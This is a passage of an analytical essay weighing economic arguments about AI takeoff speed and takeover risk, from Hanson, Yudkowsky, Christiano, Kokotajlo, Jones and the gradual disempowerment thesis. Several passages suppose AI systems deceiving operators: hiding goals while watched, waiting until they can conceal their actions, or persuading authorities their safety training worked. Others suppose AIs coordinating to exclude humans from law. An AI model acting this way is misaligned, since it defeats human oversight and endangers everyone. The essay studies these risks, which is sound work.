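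Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar problems, such as guessing how long a project will take, but thinks it fails when the causes behind a trend change. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, doubled computing power at a steady pace for decades, but that trend would be a poor guide to progress by minds that ran a million times faster. He compares self-improving AI to the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted from the nine billion years before it.

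Hanson replied that every new thing differs from older things in its details, and that what matters is which general concepts still fit. He trusts the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers have tested them over decades. Yudkowsky answered that those researchers had tested the concepts only on humans.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) questions when the method applies. Nobody would use the history of economic eras to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could kill everyone on Earth. The bomb would change the world economy in minutes, far faster than any past transition, but that speed would be no reason to doubt it could happen. The example shows that a trend in growth rates cannot by itself rule out a sudden disaster, though it does not show that AI resembles a bomb.

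Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that long-run trends are only weakly suggestive, and he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at 25% to 50%. His estimate that the total risk of takeover is under 1% is therefore hard to derive from the series. If the series has a 50% chance of breaking, the risk of takeover after a break must be below 2% for the total to be below 1%. If the chance of a break is 25%, the risk after a break must be below 4%. The growth record cannot support either figure, because it is no longer a guide after a break. Hanson has to base those figures on his views about how innovation works.

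### Small groups that displaced the rest

Critics also dispute the claim that large parts of the world sped up together. Modern humans began as a small population in Africa, farming began in a few regions, and industry began in Britain. Each time, people with the new way of life spread over much of the world at the expense of those without it. The other human species are extinct, and few hunter-gatherers remain.

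Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, but he argues that later innovators displaced others less. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. He gives two main reasons in his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*. Information now spreads more easily, so rivals can copy a new method before its inventors overwhelm them. Economies also depend on one another more, so an innovator's gains flow to its neighbours. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained a lot on everyone else. Hanson therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

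Hanson's test case for a small team with a head start is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thinks this team was as well placed as any to use its own tools to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concludes that building powerful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails because Engelbart's tools did little to improve the minds designing the next tools, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

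The speed of the next growth mode also weakens Hanson's reply. How far a leader gets ahead depends on how many times it can double before others copy it. If a secret takes two years to leak, an economy with Hanson's fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would grow by about a quarter in that time, while one that doubled every three months would grow 256-fold. Information would have to leak much faster than it did in the eighteenth century to keep the leader's advantage the same. Hanson grants that one of his reasons for expecting less displacement is sensitive to changes in generation times, though he considers the others robust.

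The better defence is that innovators depend on others. A company cannot grow 256-fold by itself if it must buy chips, electricity and machine parts from firms that are growing at 3% a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that a superintelligent system could build its own highly productive economy from scratch. Past transitions offer no evidence on whether it could, because no innovator has ever been able to do without suppliers and customers.

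### Many small steps or one large one

Hanson's doubts about a breakaway system rest mostly on studies of innovation. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he explained them in terms of how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. In every academic field, papers with huge numbers of citations account for a fairly small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, and even the largest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He saw computer science as similar. A striking success such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, seemed to him no lumpier than earlier successes in computing.

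Hanson also said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their design. The evidence about brains matters because the human brain is Yudkowsky's main precedent. Yudkowsky points out that humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees yet are vastly more powerful. Hanson thinks the research on human origins shows that several modest improvements made language and culture possible, and that culture then accumulated over a long time.

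Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still defends the sudden scenario. He expects a future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in the hands of a small team with little computing power. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough, but lists a few possible exceptions, such as nuclear chain reactions. He also reports that the vast majority of AI safety researchers now consider his scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and "already falsified".

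Most of Hanson's opponents have moved towards his doubts about a sudden takeover by one system. But many of them still fear an AI catastrophe, so someone can share those doubts without thinking that AI is safe.

### How long the next transition would last

Hanson extrapolated his estimate of about a decade from very few cases, and his figures have changed. In 2008 he expected the transition to take "a few years at most", after which the economy would double every week to month. By 2023 he expected the transition to take about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

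His own fitted model can give almost any length for the next transition. In that model, the transition to farming took about 2.6 times as long as the farming economy took to double, and the transition to industry takes about 68 times as long as the industrial economy takes to double. The table applies each ratio to two possible growth rates for the next mode. The last row instead assumes that transitions keep shortening by the same factor, from about 2,400 years for farming to 430 for industry and 77 for the next mode.

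| The next transition resembles | New mode doubles every 2.3 weeks | New mode doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, in doubling times | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| Industry, in doubling times | 3 years | 17 years |
| The shortening between farming and industry, in calendar years | 77 years | 77 years |

Both a decade and a period too short for a company to finish a serious safety review are well inside this range. We cannot tell which row to use from two cases that differ by a factor of 26.

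Developers might have more warning than the table suggests. An AI sector that began at a millionth of the world economy and doubled every three months would take about five years to equal the rest of the economy. For most of that time it would be small enough for its owners to study and perhaps shut down. The warning would help only if the early systems had the same faults as the later ones and those faults were visible.

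### What testing can find

Hanson bases his case for testing on ordinary business experience. Firms watch their products closely because customers leave when products fail. They also manage to control large organizations, which he regards as already "super-intelligent" compared with any one person, and competition keeps those organizations tolerable. He thinks people learn to control things by working with real examples. Nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for twentieth-century weapons or corporations, so he would save most of the effort until concrete problems appear.

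When he told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was too early for most safety work, he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Waiting adds little risk on that timetable, but much more if the transition might begin within a few years.

Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raised more practical objections. One wrote in 2023 that developers had no good measure of the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and no way to halt a training run automatically if a model crossed some limit. Ordinary software ships with many bugs, even though it is far easier to inspect than a trained AI model. A company that found a problem might carry on for fear of losing its lead, or might see its staff leave for a less cautious rival.

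These objections describe two failures, and extra time helps more with one than the other. Ten years of use will probably expose a fault that shows up in everyday operation, but will prove little about a system that behaves well because it can tell that people are watching. Hanson treats hidden intentions as one more unlikely assumption that a takeover would require. His critics expect a capable system with the wrong goals to hide them by default, since revealing them would get it shut down. The length of past transitions has no bearing on this disagreement, because farms and steam engines could not deceive the people who tested them.

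A slow transition would also offer less protection if many AI systems posed the danger together. Hanson thinks that if each AI venture were only a small part of the world, humans as a whole would do fine despite an occasional coup inside one of them. He expects AI systems to respect existing laws because they would rely on the same laws for their own protection. Yudkowsky fears that they would easily coordinate to cut humans out of the legal system. That kind of takeover could follow a slow transition in which no single system got far ahead of the others.

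### The problem of looking back as survivors

Humanity survived all three past transitions in Hanson's record, but this may not be evidence that transitions are safe, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the general problem its name in *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper about disasters such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a type of disaster has a probability P of occurring in some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Among histories that still contain observers, the share in which the disaster occurred is

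P·Q / (P·Q + 1 − P)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the disaster appears in only about 9% of the histories that anyone can look back on. A historian who took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five. As Q approaches zero, so does that percentage, however common the disaster is.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion. He accepts that some disasters could never appear in our past, but denies that this biases our estimates in the way that survivorship bias does. Someone who studies only investment funds that still exist will overrate fund managers, because the method of selection guarantees a sample of survivors. But nothing guaranteed that humanity would survive. Our existence was more likely if the risks were low, so it is evidence that they were low.

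The chance of surviving three transitions is 97% if each carries a 1% risk of extinction, and 12.5% if each carries a 50% risk. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the 1% estimate over the 50% estimate by almost eight to one. If we treat survival as given, as the anthropic shadow argument does, it favours neither.

Thomas's side seems to have the stronger argument in simple cases. A prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed the opposite result. The question is harder if the universe contains a great many civilizations, because some would then survive even at high risk. Philosophers disagree about what someone should infer from being in one of the survivors.

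Even if survival counts in full, three cases are little evidence that the risk is low. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, puts the chance of failure after three successes at one in five. This is not an estimate of AI risk, but it shows that three successes give little reassurance. The past transitions are also poor tests of the danger from AI. Early farmers had no means of killing everyone on Earth, so humanity's survival of the transition to farming is weak evidence about a technology that might provide the means.

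### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt a sudden takeover, but they do not expect a new growth mode. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as important but "normal", like electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people.

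Their case for moderate risk follows from this. An AI system can do great harm only if it has power, and organizations usually hand over important tasks after a system has proved itself on less important ones. A system that misread its instructions in dangerous ways should fail at those lesser tasks long before anyone gave it a vital one. People could also limit a system's access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents and misuse seriously, and would rather make society resilient to such harms than confine AI to a few companies.

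Like Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on having time to learn from mistakes, but their forecasts are opposite. Hanson expects an economy that doubles every few months, with a decade of warning before it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such economy soon, because adoption is slow. Evidence of very rapid adoption would therefore damage their argument but leave Hanson's largely intact.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group pointed out that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Slow diffusion would also offer less protection if the danger arose inside an AI company that used its own systems to do research, because those systems could become very capable before most of the economy had adopted them.

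Members of the two camps later published a joint article in *Asterisk*, in November 2025, to look for common ground. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that AI that capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. That narrows the dispute to whether such AI is near and how quickly anyone could put it to use.

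### What growth data can support

The growth record supports less of Hanson's argument than it appears to. His fitted series measures total world output, so it cannot show whether a transition began in one place or in many at once, and any claim about this needs other historical evidence.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Another growth transition is likely | Growth data, from very few cases |
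| AI will cause it | A judgement about what AI can do |
| Large parts of the world sped up together | The history of who adopted farming and industry, and how fast |
| The transition will last about a decade | Growth data, with a rule for extrapolating that the data do not determine |
| One system cannot break away from the rest | Studies of innovation, and assumptions about AI |
| Testing will reveal dangerous goals | Claims about AI systems and the companies that build them |
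| Humans stay safe if no system breaks away | Claims about law, competition and cooperation among AIs |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that there will be another growth transition or that it would last ten years, but they still conclude that a sudden takeover is unlikely. Yudkowsky could accept Hanson's growth figures for every past era and still fear a sudden takeover. Both estimates of the danger depend on the claims about AI in the last three rows.

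## Whether faster growth would come before the danger

Hanson's reassurance depends on people noticing trouble while they can still act, and a jump in economic growth could be one warning. Governments publish growth figures regularly, and world product combines AI's contributions across the economy, from drug design to driving. If an AI able to overpower humanity could also multiply output, weaker AI should raise output noticeably beforehand, so the danger would arrive during an obvious boom.

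### Four-year and one-year doublings

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed calling takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

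An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19% a year, compounded, while one that doubles in a single year grows by 100%. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41%).

Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate under Bostrom's older definition, which AI Impacts compares with Christiano's. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years.

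In a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of economic growth far faster than any on record. AI would generate trillions of dollars in revenue and would probably dominate government debate. In the most extreme fast takeoff, growth would still be about 3% in the last year before AI transformed the economy, and the only safeguards would be those people had set up under ordinary conditions.

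### How much notice an automated sector would give

A sector's contribution to total growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. In Christiano's example from the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the automated sector makes up a tenth of the economy. If it doubles every two years, it grows by 41% a year and adds 4.1 percentage points to total growth. If it doubles every year, it adds 10 points.

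Suppose the sector doubles every two years and the rest of the economy grows at 3%. Total growth would be about 7% in the first year, 12% in the fourth and 22% in the eighth. World product could not double in a single year unless the sector more than doubled, because an economy cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing sector. Christiano therefore had good reason to think such a sector was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff.

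The faster a sector grows, the less warning there is before it overtakes the rest of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years and hardly affect GDP until just before it overtook everything else. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is AI output plus human output. The table shows the results when human output grows at 3% a year. Year 5 is the first year in which world product doubles.

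| AI output each year | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | World product over years 1–4 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% | × 2.2 | Slow |
| Quadruples | 4% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 100% | × 1.7 | Fast |
| Grows tenfold | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 100% | × 1.3 | Fast |

The dividing line is a little over threefold growth. In the second row, the economy still has a year of 12% growth and a year of 36% before the doubling, which is a lot of warning for a takeoff that counts as fast. The third row has one unusual year. The number of unusual years matters more than the labels, and it depends on how fast AI output is growing when it becomes large.

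Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected that growth to slow because most work still requires both AI and people, factories and computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace. But AI systems might work mostly on AI research, so they could speed up their own progress once they matched millions of human workers, long before they matched billions. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow.

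### Yudkowsky's sudden end

Yudkowsky expects no economic boom before the catastrophe. In a written debate with Christiano about *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he gave his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Yudkowsky thinks institutions hold GDP to its trend. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely speed up delivery. An AI that could drive safely would still need permission to use the roads. He expects rules like these to keep AI out of most of the economy until some system is capable enough to act without anyone's permission.

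He also argues that a small gain in ability can completely change what an AI does. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would behave well because it would expect to get caught, but once it could hide everything, it would have no reason to wait. The operators might see nothing wrong until it acted.

Christiano's case depends on the premise that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would produce almost as much growth and almost as much military power. Yudkowsky calls this a "massively invalid reasoning step". He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano attributes this gap to the fact that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Companies do train AI to be useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

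That reply is good for abilities that customers pay for, but weaker for the abilities that make AI dangerous. Christiano observes that the features of a technology that nobody is optimizing often change rapidly. No company is trying to sell a system that deceives its operators, so if that ability emerges as a by-product of training, we can't conclude from his reasoning that it would emerge gradually.

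Yudkowsky's claim about institutions seems too strong as a claim about the whole world. Regulators in one country can keep out a technology that would add half a percent to growth. They would find it much harder to keep out one that was adding 20% in a neighbouring country.

### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before any visible disaster, perhaps when a company finishes training a system with the wrong goals or a government adopts a safety method that doesn't work. His argument therefore doesn't require growth to stay flat until the disaster.

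Kokotajlo sees no reason why faster growth and the point of no return should arrive together, since each would follow from some set of AI abilities after a different delay. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Political influence might need only one very capable system. If that system cost a million dollars a day to run, the yearly total would be $365 million, which is less than 0.0004% of world product and too small to show up in growth statistics.

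In another of his scenarios, an AI with bad goals might not need to seize power, because it only has to persuade the authorities that its safety training worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. He also considers a cold war in which governments keep the best AI for themselves, and weapons that make it easier to destroy civilization than to enrich it. He thinks dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth.

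His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, but growth in world product did not speed up much until about 1850. Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

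The precedent shows that total world output can fail to reflect a decisive shift in power. People might still have seen the shift coming, since the ships and forts were in plain view and north-west Europe's economy had probably been growing for centuries. Kokotajlo accepts that the analogy is far from perfect and that faster growth might come before the danger, but in a later review of the essay he wrote that most of the risk comes from cases in which it does not.

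Christiano remained unconvinced when they discussed it. He expects AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier ones, so firms could put each generation to work and raise growth in the months or years before a much better one appeared. They mainly disagree about whether firms can deploy a new system faster than laboratories can replace it. If firms can, people will see growth speed up before the danger arrives; otherwise, the economy will still be absorbing one generation when a far more dangerous one appears.

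Tom Davidson's forecasts suggest watching AI laboratories, because he expects AI to automate AI research earlier than cognitive work as a whole. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, assuming it gets there by 2100. He also gives odds for the same change within AI research alone.

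| Length of takeoff | Counted in the whole economy | Counted in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

By these odds, someone who tracked automation in AI research would have a 70% chance of at least three years' notice, compared with 50% for someone who tracked automation in the wider economy. The economic measure counts tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not firms use it for them, so the change would appear in output even later, after firms had reorganized around AI.

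### Slow benefits and quick harms

Charles Jones expects weak links to hold growth back for decades, but he does not find this reassuring. In the abstract of his 2026 essay, he writes that weak links slow the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory. By contrast, Princeton (2026), which summarizes a presentation by Jones and Tonetti, lists among its lessons that humanity may have time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks.

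The growth formulas can show why. Suppose payments account for 2% of the economy and, as in the earlier example of two groups of tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If payments work at a fraction a of their normal capacity and everything else is unchanged, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.02/a + 0.98)

Unlimited payment services would raise output by only 2%. But an attack that cut payments to a tenth of normal would reduce output by 15%, and one that cut them to a hundredth would reduce it by 66%. A month of the 66% loss would cost about 5.5% of a year's output, more than the world economy normally grows in a year.

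A few people may also be enough to cause harm, while the benefits depend on many. As Future Economist put it after attending one of Jones's lectures, the largest gains require AI to automate every task in a chain, but limited deployment can cause harm. An attacker can use a new system on the day it becomes available, before a hospital has retrained its staff and started saving money with it.

Weak links hinder attackers too. An attack that needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only 35% of the time. Defenders can also find substitutes, such as cash and backup records, so the elasticity of substitution rises over the following weeks and the damage shrinks. A collapse of the payment system would be a disaster, but people could recover from it, so it is not an existential risk. The virology laboratory is the more serious example. In his slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones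 imagines a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. Whether such a virus could end humanity depends on biology and public health, which the growth model does not cover.

His argument does show that the danger could come before faster growth, the reverse of the order Christiano expects. Weak links can keep growth near 2% without protecting the economy, because the tasks that AI still cannot do would not stop someone from using it to break the system.

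### AI ability and economic growth in 2026

A gap already exists between what AI can do and how fast the economy grows. In the same slides, Jones notes that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. He contrasts such results with 150 years of automation that never moved American growth far from 2% a year.

Similarly, a technology can improve enormously while its measured share of the economy shrinks. Future Economist cites Jones's observation that the share of income going to computer equipment rose a little in the 1990s and then fell, because prices dropped faster than computers took on new tasks.

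The gap supports one premise of Kokotajlo's argument, that AI can become much more capable before economic growth speeds up. Anyone who judged AI only by growth figures would have missed how good it had become at writing software.

An AI system's high score on a coding exam doesn't show that faster growth or the point of no return is near. Software is such a small part of the economy that even an unlimited free supply would raise output only once, by a few percent. Spread over several years, that increase would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in growth. The exam also doesn't measure whether a system could escape human control.

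The gap is also consistent with Christiano's model, which predicts ordinary growth until a few years before the first one-year doubling. According to the table above, if the world economy is growing at about 3% now and AI output triples each year, that doubling would come no earlier than about 2031. If AI output grows tenfold each year, it could come in 2029. Yudkowsky also predicts ordinary growth in 2026, so an ordinary year would be weak evidence for either view over the other. A year of 10% world growth with people still in control would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

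### Low growth as evidence of low risk

Ordinary growth is evidence that the danger is not close, but only to the extent that growth would rise first. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a boom always starts at least three years before a catastrophe or that growth does not rise beforehand. On either view, they put the chance of catastrophe within three years at 20%.

Suppose the growth figures then turn out to be ordinary. On the first view, this rules out a catastrophe within three years, while on the second the chance is still 20%. Ordinary growth was also somewhat more likely on the second view, so the probability of that view rises slightly, to about 56%. The overall chance of a catastrophe within three years falls from 20% to 11%.

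The ordinary growth figures roughly halve the estimated near-term risk in this example, and would lower it further for someone who trusted Christiano's view more. But they cannot bring the estimate below what the no-warning view contributes, and further years of ordinary growth would make that view more likely. They are also almost no use for estimating the risk after the three years, since a boom that has not started yet may start later.

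## Whether people would lose their place in an AI economy

Faster growth could be part of the danger as well as a sign of it. Hanson expects humanity to come through the next growth transition partly because it came through the earlier ones, but not every group did. Those who ran the faster economy multiplied, while many others lost their land, independence or lives. If machines do most of the work in the next economy, all of humanity could, for the first time, be among those who don't run the faster economy. On this reading, the comparison with the transitions to farming and industry should raise the estimate of risk.

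### Who lost in earlier transitions

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers still dispute how much competition, climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups each contributed. The two species interbred, so most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

Farming fed far more people per acre than foraging, and farmers eventually took over most of the farmable land. In some regions they moved in and outnumbered the foragers, while in others the foragers took up farming. Much later, industrial powers conquered most of Africa and large parts of Asia, and Indian weavers lost much of their market to British mills. Historians disagree about how much of India's industrial decline was due to the mills and how much to political collapse within India.

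These cases only partly support the pessimistic reading. Neanderthals vanished in the middle of Hanson's hunting era, when no new growth mode was starting, and Europeans conquered most of the Americas before they had factories. Both cases show what can happen when one group gains a large advantage over another, but a new growth mode did not cause either.

Other groups avoided losing their place by joining the new economy. Japan, for example, industrialized in the nineteenth century and kept its independence. People can join an AI economy by owning and using AI systems, but they cannot copy themselves or think as fast as machines. The main dispute is whether ownership would protect them.

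### The working horse

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether computers might do to people what tractors had done to horses, which could not join the mechanised economy at all. Edwards (2026) reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts returned to the question in January, and sums up their view of how worried people should be as "quite, but not too much".

For most of the Industrial Revolution, machines did not reduce the number of horses. The United States had about 4.3 million horses in 1840 (Albrecht 2026, *You are not a horse*) and more than 21 million horses and mules by 1900, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which excerpts an essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still ploughed the fields and carried goods over short distances until engines became small enough to do that work too.

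| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

The 1915 figure comes from an article in The Atlantic quoted in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026). The others are official counts from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. They show a fall of about 87% between 1920 and 1958. Albrecht's figures imply a slightly steeper fall because they compare all American horses in 1920 (27.3 million) with only farm animals in 1960.

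Tractors replaced horses and mules slowly. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Csorba writes that farms eventually switched partly because tractors worked faster and, in one study from the South, cut the cost of some operations by up to half. Small farms were also merging into larger ones that could afford a tractor, partly because their owners had found jobs elsewhere.

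The economic reasons for the decline in horses are less clear than its size. In England, working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924, according to a passage in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The passage argues that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that this wage no longer paid for their feed. Yet fewer horses should have made feed cheaper. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that America's farm horses and mules had been eating the output of about 22% of the country's harvested cropland. Other costs, such as stabling and the farmer's time, may have mattered more because tractors didn't reduce them.

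Slaughter explains little of the early decline in horses and mules. By Csorba's figures, the number killed for pet food in inspected plants equaled only 6% of the population's fall in 1940, but 49% in 1956. Before the war, the population seems to have fallen mostly because farmers stopped breeding replacements.

Machines left the demand for horses intact for about a century and then destroyed it within a few decades, so two centuries of machines raising wages do not guarantee that the next machines will. But horses, unlike people, owned nothing, had no say in government and did not decide how many foals to have. Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies* reports that Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves expected people to use their votes to avoid the fate of the horse.

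### From land to labour, and perhaps to capital

The scarcity of labour that raised wages in the industrial era also made the economy depend on workers. In the podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), Korinek says the Industrial Revolution moved the economy from one based mainly on land to one based mainly on labour. He puts workers' current share of output at roughly two-thirds. If AI systems and robots replaced workers instead of assisting them, much of that income would go to the owners of capital, and the economy would no longer depend on workers.

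The most important difference between AI and industrialization is that AI could leave people without a place in the economy. During industrialization, factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers, literate employees and taxes on wages. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the power to withhold work as leverage that automation could remove. It suggests replacing that leverage by giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power that only that citizen could use or rent out.

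Being needed has never been enough to give people influence. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved but gave them no power. Workers gained influence when they could also organize, move to another employer or vote. Still, it is hard to think of a large group that kept its influence for long when nobody needed its work, taxes or soldiers, unless it owned a great deal of property.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "intelligence curse", in which a government that can tax AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. The idea is modelled on the theory that states rich in natural resources tend to become less democratic and less developed. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people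 in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They better illustrate a different outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run. Norway shows that oil wealth need not lead to that outcome either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a fund for the benefit of most citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so its example may apply only to countries whose institutions are strong before the money arrives.

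### The labour share in 2026

American workers already receive a smaller share of income than at any time since records began in 1947. The share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

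The 52.8% figure covers only nonfarm businesses, as a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows, though news reports variously describe it as a share of GDP or of national income. Because the series leaves out government, among other things, the gap between 52.8% and Korinek's two-thirds does not measure how much workers have lost.

AI cannot have caused most of the decline. In Phillips's chart, the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came long before chatbots. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). The drop of almost a percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026 is too recent to attribute to anything with confidence.

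Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 30%, their total pay would be five times as large. *Resolving the automation paradox* even finds that, in a competitive economy, policies that raise the labour share can lower wages. But it warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital. The labour share is therefore a poor measure of how well people live, but a reasonable one of how much the economy depends on their work.

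### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues turned this worry into an account of existential risk in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their scenario, people lose control without any AI system seizing power or plotting with others. This happens because AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, and each decision to use it makes sense to whoever makes it.

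The process starts in the economy, where firms replace workers with AI, and then managers too, because firms that keep slower human decision-makers lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, less of the world's spending comes from ordinary people, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

Culture would change at the same time, as AI systems came to produce most of the songs, news and arguments that people absorb and to provide much of their company. In the past, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. That check would weaken once the economy ran without human labour, so beliefs that harm people could spread further.

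People would lose their place in the state last. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI filled those roles, a government could function while ignoring the public. Ministers might keep their titles but rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

Each change would make the others harder to reverse. Companies that had automated could lobby for laws that favoured more automation, and a culture shaped by AI might make the handover seem natural. Citizens who objected would have less money and fewer allies in government, and threatening to strike would give them no leverage.

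People losing their place in the economy would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss were permanent. Even then, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous. Growth figures might not reveal the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity explodes while human control and the real benefit to people collapse.

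*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an early study of individuals, examines how people use AI models and looks for cases where relying on one distorts their picture of reality, displaces their own value judgements or leads them to act against their values. Taking a model's advice does not count by itself. Such cases matter to the people involved, but they provide little evidence about whether institutions are starting to exclude humans, which is a larger and more lasting change.

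### Resistance and measurement

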